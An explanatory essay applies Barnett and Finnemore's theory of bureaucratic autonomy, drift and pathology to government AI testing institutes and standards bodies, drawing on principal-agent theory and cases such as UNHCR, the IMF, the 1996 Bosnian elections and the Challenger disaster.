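# Do AI safety institutes and standards bodies drift from their mandates? Barnett and Finnemore's theory of bureaucratic autonomy and pathology

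## What does it mean for a public body to drift from its mandate?

Bureaucratic drift occurs when a public body moves away from the task its creators gave it. Much of the research on it concerns the American Congress, which passes laws and leaves federal agencies to work out the details. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of how those agencies write rules, applies the term to policies that differ from the ones lawmakers wanted. In 1999 the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* that international organisations such as the World Bank and the United Nations gain power of their own because they are bureaucracies, and that the same bureaucratic features can lead them to defeat their own missions. This argument may also apply to the government institutes that test advanced AI and the committees that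 write technical standards for it.

An international organisation (IO) is a body that states set up and that has its own permanent staff. IOs make loans, run relief operations and peacekeeping missions, and define categories that governments use, such as "refugee".

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI systems. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies without regulatory powers. They mainly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and they produce test results, testing methods and guidance. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the US institute, is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring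 "uplift", the help that a model gives users beyond what they already know. Both the British and the American institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. The UK institute is now the AI Security Institute, and the US institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) explained that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

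A standards body writes technical standards by committee. Examples are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the European pair CEN-CENELEC. Each standard lists requirements that a company can follow and an auditor can check.

### What happens after the founding

Most theories of international organisations (IOs) in the 1990s came from economics. Economists who believe in efficient markets have to explain why firms exist, and they usually answer that a firm saves people the cost of bargaining over every transaction with poor information. Scholars of international relations argued similarly that states create IOs so that they can cooperate even though they fear cheating and know too little about each other's conduct. This explains why IOs are founded but very little about what happens in the decades afterwards. Scholars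 filled that gap by assuming that states would close any organisation that stopped performing, so any that still existed must be useful.

Barnett and Finnemore rejected the assumption that international organisations (IOs) do what they claim to do, and treated this as a question to investigate case by case. IOs often produced self-defeating results repeatedly, yet states neither punished nor dismantled them. Many organisations have nothing like a balance sheet to show whether they succeed, and states may support one more for the values it stands for than for its output. Similarly, a government's decision to renew an AI institute's budget does not show that the institute does its job.

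### Mandates, principals and agents

A mandate is the task that a body's creators gave it, as stated in its founding or governing documents. The UK AI Security Institute has the task of giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". NIST's web page for the US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lists six tasks. These include making voluntary agreements with AI developers and leading tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They also include serving as industry's main point of contact in government and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Helping industry is therefore part of the US mandate, so friendliness to companies is not in itself a departure from it.

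It also matters who can change the text. An agency can quickly revise a web page. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the US institute into law. Changing any mandate in that law would require another act of Congress.

The party that delegates a task is the principal, and the party that carries it out is the agent. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope, which the principal can take back. The definition is deliberately narrow in that a principal must be able both to grant the authority and to revoke it. Voters are therefore the principals of legislators, while campaign donors and the press are third parties with influence. By this test, the companies whose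 models an institute examines are not its principals, even if the institute relies on them, as the AI Security Institute does, for example, for access to leading models before release.

Barnett and Finnemore questioned the vocabulary of principal-agent analysis, which assumes that the two parties want different things. A lawyer plainly has interests apart from the client's, since the lawyer would be in business without that client. But states create an international organisation and write its mission statement, so it is unclear where its separate interests would come from. Scholars of American government had proposed that agencies want bigger budgets and wider jurisdiction, but Barnett and Finnemore pointed out that many officials of NATO and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe opposed expanding their own organisations. Their alternative starts from what the sociologist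 Max Weber called rational-legal authority, which rests on impersonal rules and offices rather than on a person or a tradition.

Hawkins and colleagues see less of a difficulty, because the principal-agent framework makes no assumptions about what agents want and leaves that to each particular theory. If they are right, the two approaches can work together. Principal-agent analysis describes who answers to whom, and Barnett and Finnemore try to explain why the staff might come to want something different from what their principals want.

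### Who moves the body away from its task

Staff drift is movement away from the mandate that begins with the body's own staff. Hawkins and colleagues call any independent action that the principal does not want "slack". They divide it into shirking, where the agent makes too little effort, and slippage, where the agent shifts policy towards its own preferences. Staff drift is closest to slippage. It may not be the norm in international organizations. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) compares United Nations institutions and describes slack as occasional.

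Political redirection is a change of mission, leadership or reporting line that the principals impose. A body can depart from its founders' intentions this way even if its staff obey every instruction. Britain's prime minister moved the UK institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The move changed the institute's reporting line but not the wording of its mission. A theory of bureaucratic culture does not explain such a decision. Robert Keohane, a theorist of international cooperation, made a related point to Barnett and Finnemore when he said that international organizations often pursue a policy because they are weak and have no autonomy.

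Capture is a lasting shift in a public body's work towards the interests of the firms it examines or regulates. Because this definition specifies who benefits but not who started the change, capture can also involve staff drift or political redirection. Hawkins and colleagues describe two routes for outside influence. A third party can influence the principals, who then give the agent new instructions, or it can bypass them and influence the agent directly.

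The routes to drift are hard to tell apart from outside. In November 2026 ABC News reported, citing two former officials, that the US institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the executive was politicising the work and that the institute might mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. If both happened, redirection by the executive would have led to capture by industry. These were fears about what might follow, however, and other observers thought closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

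### Autonomy, drift and pathology

Autonomy is a body's capacity to form and pursue aims that its principals did not dictate. A body can have that capacity for years without using it against anyone. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish autonomy from discretion, the leeway that a principal grants on purpose. A commander who orders a lieutenant to take a hill but leaves the tactics open has granted discretion. United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq had much discretion over which sites to inspect and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for specific results. The case suggests that autonomy can serve a mission, because inspectors and institutes that test AI models are of little use unless they are free to report results their principals did not hope for.

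A public body drifts when it actually moves away from its mandate, and the move can be an improvement. Laws and mandates stay fixed while the world changes. The abstract of a talk at Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy* uses "drift" for this problem, the changing effect of an unchanged law. It reports a formal result that agency autonomy, combined with a supermajority requirement for legislation, can make policy less vulnerable to outside change. So staff who depart from an outdated instruction may serve its purpose better than staff who follow it. They have still drifted, and a principal can fairly object that the choice was not theirs to make.

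Barnett and Finnemore call behaviour dysfunctional if it undermines the body's publicly stated mission, whatever the cause. They reserve "pathology" for dysfunction that comes from the organisation's own bureaucratic culture, through five mechanisms such as treating rules as ends in themselves. An institute that fails because the legislature cut its budget is dysfunctional but not pathological. A strong culture isn't necessarily harmful, since many businesses cultivate one to encourage good conduct.

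A body's public mission is an awkward standard for judging it when politicians rewrite that mission. A body that has abandoned its original task can look functional under the new mission. Anyone who judges an institute therefore has to state the date of the mandate they are using.

### A hypothetical institute

Suppose a government founds an institute solely to test whether AI models would help someone make a biological weapon. A year later, the institute has run a handful of these tests and spent most of its money measuring how well chatbots change people's political opinions. A reader could not tell why from its published reports. The explanation depends on who began the change, what the institute's principals wanted at the time, who gained, and what happened to the mission.

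| | Staff drift | Political redirection | Capture | Sound use of discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who began the change?** | The head of testing, a psychologist who hired other psychologists | The minister, in a letter sent before an election | AI companies, which delayed access for biology tests and gave it freely for persuasion tests | The staff, who told the minister before they started |
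| **What did the principals want at the time?** | Biology tests; the minister kept asking for them | Persuasion tests | Biology tests, though nobody in the ministry checked | Protection from biological weapons, by whatever tests worked best |
| **Who gained?** | The staff, in publications and reputation | The minister, who could point to action on a public worry | The companies, which avoided findings that might hold up a release | The minister, who got better evidence |
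| **What happened to the mission?** | It lapsed without anyone deciding that it should | The minister replaced it | It lapsed, and stayed that way in later years | It continued: the staff studied whether a chatbot could talk a laboratory supplier into releasing a dangerous order |

Discretion covers the choice of means, so it allows persuasion research only where that research serves the biological task, as it does in the laboratory supplier case. If the staff instead thought political persuasion was the graver danger, they should have asked for a new mandate. If they switched without asking and turned out to be right, the switch would still be staff drift, though it would have improved on the mandate.

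Any single answer can mislead. Staff gain reputation from almost anything they do well, so a list of publications proves little. Capture is by definition lasting, so one year is too short to establish it; the evidence would be stronger if the institute also dropped other topics that companies disliked. Principals can also disagree. If the legislature voted the money for biology and the minister ordered persuasion tests, staff cannot satisfy both. Dated letters, planning memos and access agreements are the best evidence, because they show whether the minister ordered the change or approved it after staff had made it. To establish pathology, an investigator would also have to show that the institute's own habits kept the biology tests from resuming, for instance because the persuasion tests had become standard procedure and nobody thought to question them.

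Whether a body has drifted would also depend on the wording of its actual mandate. The UK institute lists "human influence" among its research areas, so a year of persuasion work there might be lopsided but would still fall within its mission. The US institute's mandate names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, though the words "such as" leave the list open. A separate task covers malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, so a study of persuasion by an adversary's chatbot would fit the US mandate more easily than the same study of an American chatbot.

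The questions give a mixed result for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US institute and published in October 2026. It measures how far AI models help with work that could serve good or harmful ends. Scale ran it on roughly 30 models and found that they mostly answered even the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the idea for the partnership came from Scale's dealings with the institute, and that the government chose chemistry as the subject. The project fits the institute's mission, because the US mandate includes chemical weapons. Scale also gained, because its business is building tests, and its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that it could easily build more of them in any domain the government cares about. A company's gain is not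 capture if the principals wanted the work and the work serves the mission. But the claim that the government chose the subject comes from Fenkell, and the institute's own records would be better evidence than the word of its contractual partner.

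## Why would an organisation created by states gain power of its own?

Barnett and Finnemore argued that international organisations have power that states did not give them, even though states write their charters and can ignore their advice. Most of these organisations have no soldiers of their own and little money compared with the governments they deal with. Barnett and Finnemore traced the power to people's willingness to obey rules and offices, and to the staff's control of expertise and information. They also noted that by the 1990s existing organisations, rather than states, were creating most of the new ones.

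### Why people obey an office

Max Weber wanted to know why people accept orders. Some follow a leader with exceptional personal gifts, and others obey a lord because tradition put him there. Modern citizens mostly obey whoever holds an office. A taxpayer pays an inspector she has never met, and would pay the inspector's replacement, because the law attaches the right to collect tax to the job. Weber called this rational-legal authority. It is legal because it rests on procedures and written rules, and rational because officials use knowledge that society accepts as relevant to work out which rules will achieve a goal.

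Barnett and Finnemore (2004) identified four defining traits of bureaucracies in *Rules for the World*, the book that grew out of their article. The first is hierarchy, in which each official has a defined area of work and answers to a superior. The second is continuity, because the job is a full-time salaried career with a prospect of promotion. The third is impersonality, which means that work follows set rules meant to keep out whim and politics. The fourth is expertise, since the organisation hires on merit, trains its people and controls access to its files.

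Weber thought bureaucracy was a great achievement because it brought precision and continuity to complicated tasks. He also called it an "iron cage", because he feared that officials could escape their creators' control and dominate the society they were supposed to serve. Part of the reason is that rules are hard to argue with. An official who rejects an application can say the rules require it. The official claims no personal power, so the applicant has nobody in particular to blame.

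United Nations peacekeepers rely on this kind of authority. They present themselves as neutral people who only carry out the Security Council's resolutions. According to Barnett and Finnemore, UN officials knew their influence depended on this image and worked hard to protect it, especially against the suspicion that they worked for one of the great powers.

### Expertise and the appearance of neutrality

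Officials also know things that politicians don't. A minister who cannot check a forecast has to trust the people who made it, and those people usually decide which options the minister sees. Weber concluded that specialised knowledge helps officials carry out instructions efficiently but also gives them power over the people instructing them. Sometimes officials have to shape policy because nobody else understands the problem well enough.

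The World Bank had far more influence over development policy than its share of aid money would suggest. For decades it attracted many of the best-regarded development experts, and other specialists relied on its models and reports. An organisation's influence can also rest on knowledge that isn't scientific. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, drew its standing from its long experience of relief work and its role in applying refugee law.

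This argument also complicates the usual defence of international organisations, that they inform states about each other's conduct. An organisation that collects reports from every member ends up knowing more than any single member does. This extra knowledge is harmless if its staff have no aims of their own, but if they do, it gives them an advantage over the states they report to.

Both sources of power work by making officials appear to serve others rather than exercise power. People accept a technical ruling more readily than a political one, so officials gain influence by appearing to have no politics. But Weber thought that some set of cultural values, good or bad, always stood behind a bureaucracy's practical purposes. Officials who claim to be neutral may still be sincere. A World Bank economist, for example, can believe that a growth model is neutral even though someone chose growth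 as the thing to measure.

A large survey casts doubt on how much the appearance of neutrality matters. In *The heart of bureaucratic power*, Liese, Herold and colleagues (2021) surveyed policy officials in national ministries in 121 countries about nine international bureaucracies that advise on agriculture or finance. Officials rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they recognised each body's expert authority. Seeing a body as impartial made no difference to that rating, and seeing it as objective made the smallest difference of the factors that had any effect. The strongest predictor was believing that the body dealt effectively with global problems. There were also some signs that knowledge gaps increased deference.

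The survey supports the claim about expertise better than the claim about neutrality. However, the respondents were professional officials themselves, and the general public may care more about bias. A single survey also cannot show what happens to a body's authority after it openly takes sides. Still, if neutrality were as essential as Barnett and Finnemore suggested, ministries should have deferred less to bodies they considered partial.

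### Classifying, defining and spreading norms

Barnett and Finnemore described how IOs can use their authority, without much money or force, to sort people and events into categories, fix what important words mean, and spread norms from one country to another.

The category "refugee" shows how classification gives an organisation power. A person living outside their own country might be classed as a refugee, an economic migrant, a guest worker, an exile or an asylum seeker, and the label affects what help they receive. UNHCR's legal and working definitions strongly influence who gets which label. The category also led the agency's own officials to think of refugees as powerless by definition, so they saw no need to consult them about asylum or about being sent home. An AI institute that defines a "dangerous capability" would exercise a modest version of the same power.

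Definitions can also determine who is entitled to act. When "security" meant safety from invasion, it was the responsibility of governments and their armed forces. After the Cold War, officials in several IOs argued that it should also cover threats to individuals, including poverty, environmental damage and abuse by their own governments. An organisation could then justify involvement in a country that faced no threat of invasion. Similarly, once "development" had expanded to include rural development, basic needs and the restructuring of whole economies, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had reasons to place advisers inside governments and to influence even private matters such as family planning.

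The article cites the UN Security Council's decision to treat human rights abuses in apartheid South Africa as a threat to security. This is weak evidence that UN staff have power of their own, because states sit on the Security Council and cast its votes. The UN Development Programme's case for "human security" is a better example, because the organisation itself made the argument.

Spreading norms tends to create more work for an organisation. The UN and the European Union trained police in non-Western countries because they believed Western policing would help democracy. But professional police need courts to try the people they arrest and prisons to hold them. Courts need judges and lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law. A training course for police can therefore grow into a plan to rebuild a country's legal system, even if no one set out to expand the organisation.

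Realists, who explain world politics by the power of states, would reply that strong states mostly like these categories and norms, so the organisations may just be passing on the wishes of their most powerful members. States also have a reason to hide behind organisations. Venzke, in *International Bureaucracies from a Political Science Perspective*, discusses what the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal called "laundering". For example, a former colonial power that demanded economic reforms in exchange for a loan would look like a bully. The same demand looks more acceptable when it comes from an international lender that appears neutral, even though the power behind it belongs to the state.

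Barnett and Finnemore accepted that strong states sometimes drive what international organisations do. But they objected that realists rule out the alternative in advance, because researchers who assume that only states can act cannot detect an organisation acting on its own. They wanted researchers to trace individual policies back to whoever proposed them. That is a fair request, but it also means that the article's examples illustrate the theory more than they test it.

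### Four kinds of authority

*Rules for the World* defines authority as the ability to use institutions and language to get others to defer. It adds three kinds of authority to the rational-legal kind, because an organisation could follow its own rules perfectly and still have no influence if nobody valued its purpose.

Delegated authority comes from the tasks that states hand over. It leaves staff some discretion, because states often write vague or conflicting instructions that the staff have to interpret. Moral authority comes from standing for widely shared principles. The UN Secretary-General, for example, can claim to speak for the international community rather than for one country. Expert authority comes from specialised knowledge, and it can earn deference even where no state has delegated anything.

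The book also distinguishes being "in authority" from being "an authority". A judge is in authority because of the post and loses that authority on retirement, whereas a leading heart surgeon is an authority because of what she knows and remains one wherever she works. Delegation and rational-legal rules put an organisation in authority, expertise makes it an authority, and moral standing can do both.

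These kinds of authority can conflict. Suppose governments tell a refugee agency to speed up returns to a country that its staff consider unsafe. If the staff obey, they fulfil the task that states delegated but damage the agency's reputation for protecting refugees, whereas refusing preserves that reputation but risks a budget cut. The theory describes this dilemma well but does not predict whether the staff will obey.

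In *Inside Bureaucracy Authority & Autonomy*, a master's thesis based on a five-month internship at a UN agency, Zomerhuis (2015) objected that *Rules for the World* treats expertise as something every bureaucracy has from the start. People become experts through experience, and the same should be true of organisations. The objection matters most for young organisations, because a new body, even with well-qualified recruits, has no record yet that would give outsiders a reason to defer to it. The argument is a logical one and does not depend on what Zomerhuis observed during the internship.

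### The economists' rival explanation

William Niskanen's 1971 model of the budget-maximising bureaucrat offers an economic explanation of why public bodies pursue aims of their own. It assumes that officials want the largest budget they can get, and that they know the true cost of their work while the legislature doesn't.

Suppose an agency carries out safety inspections that cost £5 million each. The first is worth £9 million to the legislature, the second £8 million, and so on, falling by £1 million with each inspection. A well-informed legislature would buy five, since the fifth is worth exactly what it costs. But the officials don't disclose the cost of a single inspection, and they offer nine only as a package, for £45 million. The package is worth that much to the legislature, so it has no reason to refuse. The agency's budget is £20 million larger than it should be, and the public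 gains nothing overall.

Principal-agent theory is about how those who delegate can keep an agent from pursuing its own aims. They can write a tighter contract, screen the people they appoint, demand reports, or set up a second body to check the first. If monitoring and punishment are easy and effective, the agent should do roughly what its principals want. If they aren't, the agent has room to act on its own. The economic approach therefore also predicts that organisations will act independently at times, as Barnett and Finnemore acknowledged. They disagreed with it about where an organisation's aims come from.

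States write an international organisation's mission, so principal-agent theorists need some other account of what its staff want. Barnett and Finnemore pointed to detailed studies of these organisations, which found that professional norms shaped their goals and that staff argued about those goals and changed them over time. They did not want to borrow Niskanen's account, which later research on American agencies had partly confirmed and partly modified or rejected.

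Hawkins and colleagues leave each theorist to specify the agent's preferences, and add that the agent could just as well be an altruist with limited information. This answers the charge that principal-agent theory must assume selfishness, but it doesn't tell researchers which preferences to specify. A researcher who infers what an organisation wanted from what it did, and then uses that desire to explain what it did, is arguing in a circle. To avoid this, the researcher needs separate evidence of what the staff wanted, such as their training, their internal memos or the people they chose to hire.

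Both accounts can easily fit the case in Zomerhuis's thesis. UNRWA, the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees, opened an office in Brussels on its own initiative to lobby the European Union and raise money, though neither activity was part of its mandate. Niskanen would see officials seeking a bigger budget. Barnett and Finnemore could see staff who believed in their mission and needed money to carry it out. The officials' response to a large donation with conditions that harmed refugees could help distinguish the two accounts, because pure budget-maximisers would accept it.

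Cortell and Peterson, in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, proposed using organisational culture to explain what staff want and principal-agent theory to explain whether they can get it. Their success depends largely on whether they can use their powers without prior permission, and on how the voting rules affect member states' ability to agree on a response. Cortell and Peterson applied this to doctors at the World Health Organization, which issued no travel warnings before the SARS epidemic, and to judges at the World Trade Organization, who gave non-state groups a place in trade disputes. In both cases the professionals started the change, but they also needed open or tacit support from some member states.

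This division fills a gap in Barnett and Finnemore's theory, which explains much about why staff form their own views but little about when states will stop them. It also narrows the theory, because Cortell and Peterson expected independent preferences mainly where the staff were professionals or experts. Officials on loan from national governments are less likely to develop a common outlook. Even professionals may hold back if they see themselves mainly as dependent on the states that fund them.

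Some critics think that principal-agent theory fits certain bodies badly, whatever preferences one assumes. They distinguish agents, who are supposed to follow instructions, from trustees such as judges, whom states appoint for their independent judgement. Pollack (2007), in *Principal-Agent Analysis and International Delegation*, defended the theory and argued that agents and trustees lie on a continuum, since principals grant more or less discretion for many different reasons. He considered other criticisms misunderstandings, but took seriously the complaint that the theory wrongly predicts when agents will have influence.

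One such prediction is that principals will give less discretion to agents who disagree with them. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) found that this is not always true. International officials often help states design new organisations, and they sometimes gain broad discretion while openly opposing what the states want. The paper explains this with a new principal-agent theory, so the finding does not favour Barnett and Finnemore by default. The finding does suggest that principals who exercise looser control are not necessarily careless or ignorant.

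### Why the theory offers tendencies rather than laws

Barnett and Finnemore called their explanation "constitutive", meaning that it describes how something is put together and what it can do as a result. A causal explanation instead identifies what brings about an effect, such as a budget cut that leads to fewer inspections. They drew an analogy with DNA, whose double-helix structure is not enough for a doctor to predict who will fall ill, but makes causal explanations of inherited disease possible once it is known.

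Barnett and Finnemore argue that rules and specialised knowledge are what make an organisation a bureaucracy, and that both give its staff authority that does not come from states. Any bureaucracy therefore has the capacity to act independently. Whether its staff use that capacity depends on factors such as their profession, their funding and how closely states watch them. The same features can also lead to failure, since rules that give officials authority can distract them from their mission.

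This is why the theory doesn't predict that if X happens, Y must follow. Niskanen's model predicts a specific number of inspections and is wrong if the agency does something else. Barnett and Finnemore claim only that bureaucracies make certain behaviour possible and sometimes likely. This weaker claim can cover organisations as different as the IMF and UNHCR, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If an IO defies its members, it has used its autonomy, and even thirty years of obedience wouldn't disprove the theory, because the IO may have had autonomy and never needed it.

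Comparing organisations could test the theory. If bureaucratic features produce independence, bodies with more of them should act independently more often, provided that states supervise them about equally closely. A secretariat of career specialists should develop firmer views of its own than one that borrows its staff from governments for two years at a time. Zomerhuis found in Brussels that temporary employees can erode an organisation's bureaucratic character, which is consistent with this prediction. If a wider comparison found that borrowed and permanent staff behaved alike, it would cast serious doubt on the theory.

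## How can the same authority make an organisation defeat its own mission?

People defer to officials who follow rules and have specialised knowledge. Barnett and Finnemore argued that the same rules and knowledge can lead officials to work against their organisation's purpose. Someone who has applied a procedure for years may stop asking what it is for, and a department full of economists may overlook what economists are not trained to notice. Barnett and Finnemore call these failures pathologies, to distinguish them from dysfunction with other causes.

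Both terms measure an organisation against its publicly stated mission. Organisations earn much of their authority by claiming to be effective, so Barnett and Finnemore thought it particularly important to check whether they are, even though this standard can seem naive when a failure often suits somebody. For example, a government that never wanted a peacekeeping operation to succeed may be satisfied if it fails.

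### Four kinds of explanation

Theories of dysfunction differ over whether the cause is inside or outside the organisation, and whether it is material (such as money and power) or cultural (such as beliefs and habits). Barnett and Finnemore combined these distinctions in a two-by-two table and placed a well-known theory in each cell.

| | **Material cause** | **Cultural cause** |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the organisation** | Bureaucratic politics: departments compete for budgets, staff and territory | Bureaucratic culture: rules, routines and professional training turn staff away from the mission (pathology) |
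| **Outside the organisation** | Realist and neoliberal theories: states disagree, or do not want the organisation to succeed | World polity model: the organisation copies what the wider world considers legitimate, including its contradictions |

In the theory of bureaucratic politics, associated with the political scientist Graham Allison, decisions result from bargaining among officials who each have something to protect. Suppose the transport and medical divisions of a relief agency both want the larger share of a budget and settle on half each. Both keep their staff, even though the refugees mostly need doctors.

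Realists and neoliberals would blame states when an organisation defeats its own mission. Officials often have to choose between a bad policy and an awful one because governments have ruled out the good ones. Robert Keohane similarly remarked that organisations often act as they do out of weakness. More independence might fix a failure that governments caused but could make a bureaucratic pathology worse.

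In the world polity model, the cause also lies outside the organisation, but in the wider culture. For example, many agreements to control arms exports are multilateral because governments have come to regard that as the proper form, not because anyone has shown that it stops more weapons. The wider culture also contains contradictions. Liberal societies value both free markets and human equality, and an organisation that tries to honour both may adopt policies that work against each other.

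These cells overlap in practice. Many cultural theorists would deny that an organisation can be understood apart from its surroundings, and Barnett and Finnemore acknowledged that conflicting demands from states can create the internal divisions that later cause problems. A failure can therefore be partly a pathology and partly a result of outside pressure.

### Merton and Selznick

The idea that rules can displace goals is much older than the study of international organisations. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1957) argued that a bureaucracy needs reliable staff, so it encourages stronger feelings about discipline than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Staff then become attached to the rules themselves, lose sight of what the rules are for, and cannot adapt to cases the rule-makers did not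 foresee. The habits that make the organisation efficient in general therefore make it inefficient in particular cases. Pensions and promotion by seniority reinforce this by rewarding caution.

Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence in the United States. The naturalisation bureau ruled that the expedition to Antarctica had broken his residence, although he had travelled under the American flag and stayed at an American base. The result was absurd, but the officials could defend each step. Treating the base as American soil would have meant taking a position on a territorial question that was not theirs to decide.

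The goals of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency for developing the Tennessee river valley, changed under outside pressure. Philip Selznick did research there in 1942 and 1943. The agency's doctrine required local people to take an active part in its work, which caused persistent tension between universal principles and local action, according to *Institutionalization*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations. *The Fate of Ideals in the Real World* (Ansar, 2017) summarises Selznick's 1949 book as the story of how political pressures thwarted the agency's ideals. Selznick used the term "cooptation" for the process in which an organisation brings outside groups into its decisions to win their support, and those groups gain influence over its goals.

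Later research supports Selznick's point. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* analysed five years of performance data from 500 organisations and concluded that members of a public body's network can bias its work towards its better-off clients. This is closer to capture than to pathology, because the pressure starts outside the organisation. But Selznick shared Merton's worry about means and ends. In a talk looking back on the TVA book at its fiftieth anniversary, reprinted as *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, Selznick (2015) warned against separating an organisation's means from its moral ends.

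### When rules become ends

Barnett and Finnemore's version of goal displacement is the "irrationality of rationalisation", an idea they took from Weber. An organisation adopts a procedure because it serves some goal. Staff become good at the procedure, and completing it becomes their measure of success. Eventually they choose goals to suit the procedure. One observer of the World Bank noticed that its staff kept collecting the data they had always collected and derived development goals from it, instead of setting the goals first and then collecting the data they needed.

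Elections after civil wars are a more serious example. The United Nations wanted stable and just governments in the countries it helped to rebuild, and it came to treat an election as the sign that an operation had succeeded. Officials therefore sometimes held elections even when they recognised that a vote was premature or might do harm. Barnett and Finnemore argued that elections in Bosnia ratified the ethnic cleansing that the UN and outside powers had intervened to prevent.

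The Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), not the UN, was in charge of judging whether Bosnia was ready to vote in 1996. In the Dayton peace agreement, the parties asked the OSCE to certify that conditions allowed effective elections, and set a deadline of 14 September 1996. A month before the vote, the International Crisis Group's *Why the Bosnian Elections Must Be Postponed* (1996) listed the reasons to wait. Only about 100,000 of more than two million refugees and displaced people had returned, and 68 of the 75 people indicted for war crimes were still free. In the town of Doboj, displaced Serbs could get housing and food only by showing that they had registered to vote in Serb-held territory instead of their old homes. The group predicted that the results would ratify ethnic cleansing.

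When the OSCE's chairman, Flavio Cotti, certified the elections in June, he warned that without minimal improvements they could give extreme nationalists a "pseudo-democratic" legitimacy. Conditions then got worse in many respects, but the OSCE went ahead with the general elections.

Some evidence suggests that the procedure had replaced its purpose. *Elections in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Valtasaari, 2000) describes how the OSCE drew up twelve conditions for the vote. Four concerned substance, such as freedom of movement and a neutral political environment, and eight were administrative. When there was little progress on the substantive conditions, officials defined the election's integrity by administrative criteria that they could meet with hastily drafted regulations. Many international agencies in Bosnia also used elections to gauge their own success.

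But Valtasaari also reports "strong political pressure from interested governments" to keep to the timetable. Those governments had been warned of the problem, since Bosnia's ambassador told the Security Council in a *Letter dated 6 September 1996* that the Serb entity had not met the conditions for a fair vote. The International Crisis Group's *Elections in Bosnia and Herzegovina* records that the OSCE also postponed the municipal elections because of blatant manipulation of refugee registration. Officials who cared only about completing the procedure would have held those elections too. Political pressure probably explains the timing better than bureaucratic habit, but habit may help explain why officials were so ready to count a well-run vote as a success. If OSCE records showed that staff had asked for a full postponement and governments had refused, the case would no longer support the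 theory.

### One formula for every country

Officials whose work covers many places need categories that fit every place, so they leave out local detail. They also assume that technical knowledge applies equally well everywhere. Barnett and Finnemore call this "bureaucratic universalism". The assumption is often sound, and no large organisation could function without it. Problems arise when officials leave out local details that matter.

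Barnett and Finnemore's main economic example is the IMF's response to the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. As Asian currencies fell fast, the IMF prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates, roughly the remedy it had used in Latin America. Critics pointed out that the Asian governments had not been spending recklessly, so austerity did little to reassure investors. The IMF later admitted that it had made matters worse.

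People can also carry a formula from one country to another. As the UN's envoy in Cambodia, Yasushi Akashi had some success following the organisation's traditional commitment to neutrality, which in practice meant avoiding force and the appearance of taking sides. He then became the UN's Special Representative in Yugoslavia. Critics argued that he kept to the same rules in Bosnia and failed to use force to defend the "safe areas" for civilians when it was appropriate and likely to work. Merton called such cases "trained incapacity" and gave the example of chickens that have learned to come for food at the sound of a bell, and so also come when the farmer rings it to slaughter them.

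Similar policies in different places are weak evidence of universalism, because different problems can have the same solution. It would count against the theory if IMF economists had studied each Asian economy closely and still judged austerity best, or if they had varied the terms to suit each country. Any mistake they made would then be an ordinary one. Similarly, if Akashi asked for more freedom to use force and governments refused, the rules he learned in Cambodia explain very little.

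### How exceptions become normal

Organisations can also fail by relaxing their standards a little at a time. Barnett and Finnemore took this mechanism, the "normalisation of deviance", from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In their account, officials bend a rule after calculating that the risk is small. Nothing goes wrong, so they bend it again, and the exception gradually becomes standard practice. After enough staff have left, nobody remembers that the practice was once considered a risk.

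*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas escaping between the sections of its booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

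Vaughan found from documents in the National Archives that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision procedure. She had expected to find managers who had broken the rules to keep to a schedule. *System Effects*, a later chapter that compares the accident with the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, explains how careful people came to accept a growing risk. Every shuttle mission produced unexpected problems with many parts, so a new problem did not by itself cause alarm. When O-rings came back eroded, a later flight would often show less damage or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the fault. They saw unusually bad damage as a freak event and recurring damage as part of the machine's normal behaviour.

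NASA held an open, adversarial four-level review before each launch, but the senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information. Once the engineers had judged a certain amount of erosion acceptable, later assessments relied on that judgement, and the reviewers confirmed it instead of rejecting it.

In their summary of Vaughan's findings, Barnett and Finnemore describe officials who knowingly bend rules. But the people Vaughan studied felt safe because they had followed all the rules. The deviance was in the equipment, which did not perform as its designers expected. An audit that checked only whether staff had followed procedure might well have approved the launch.

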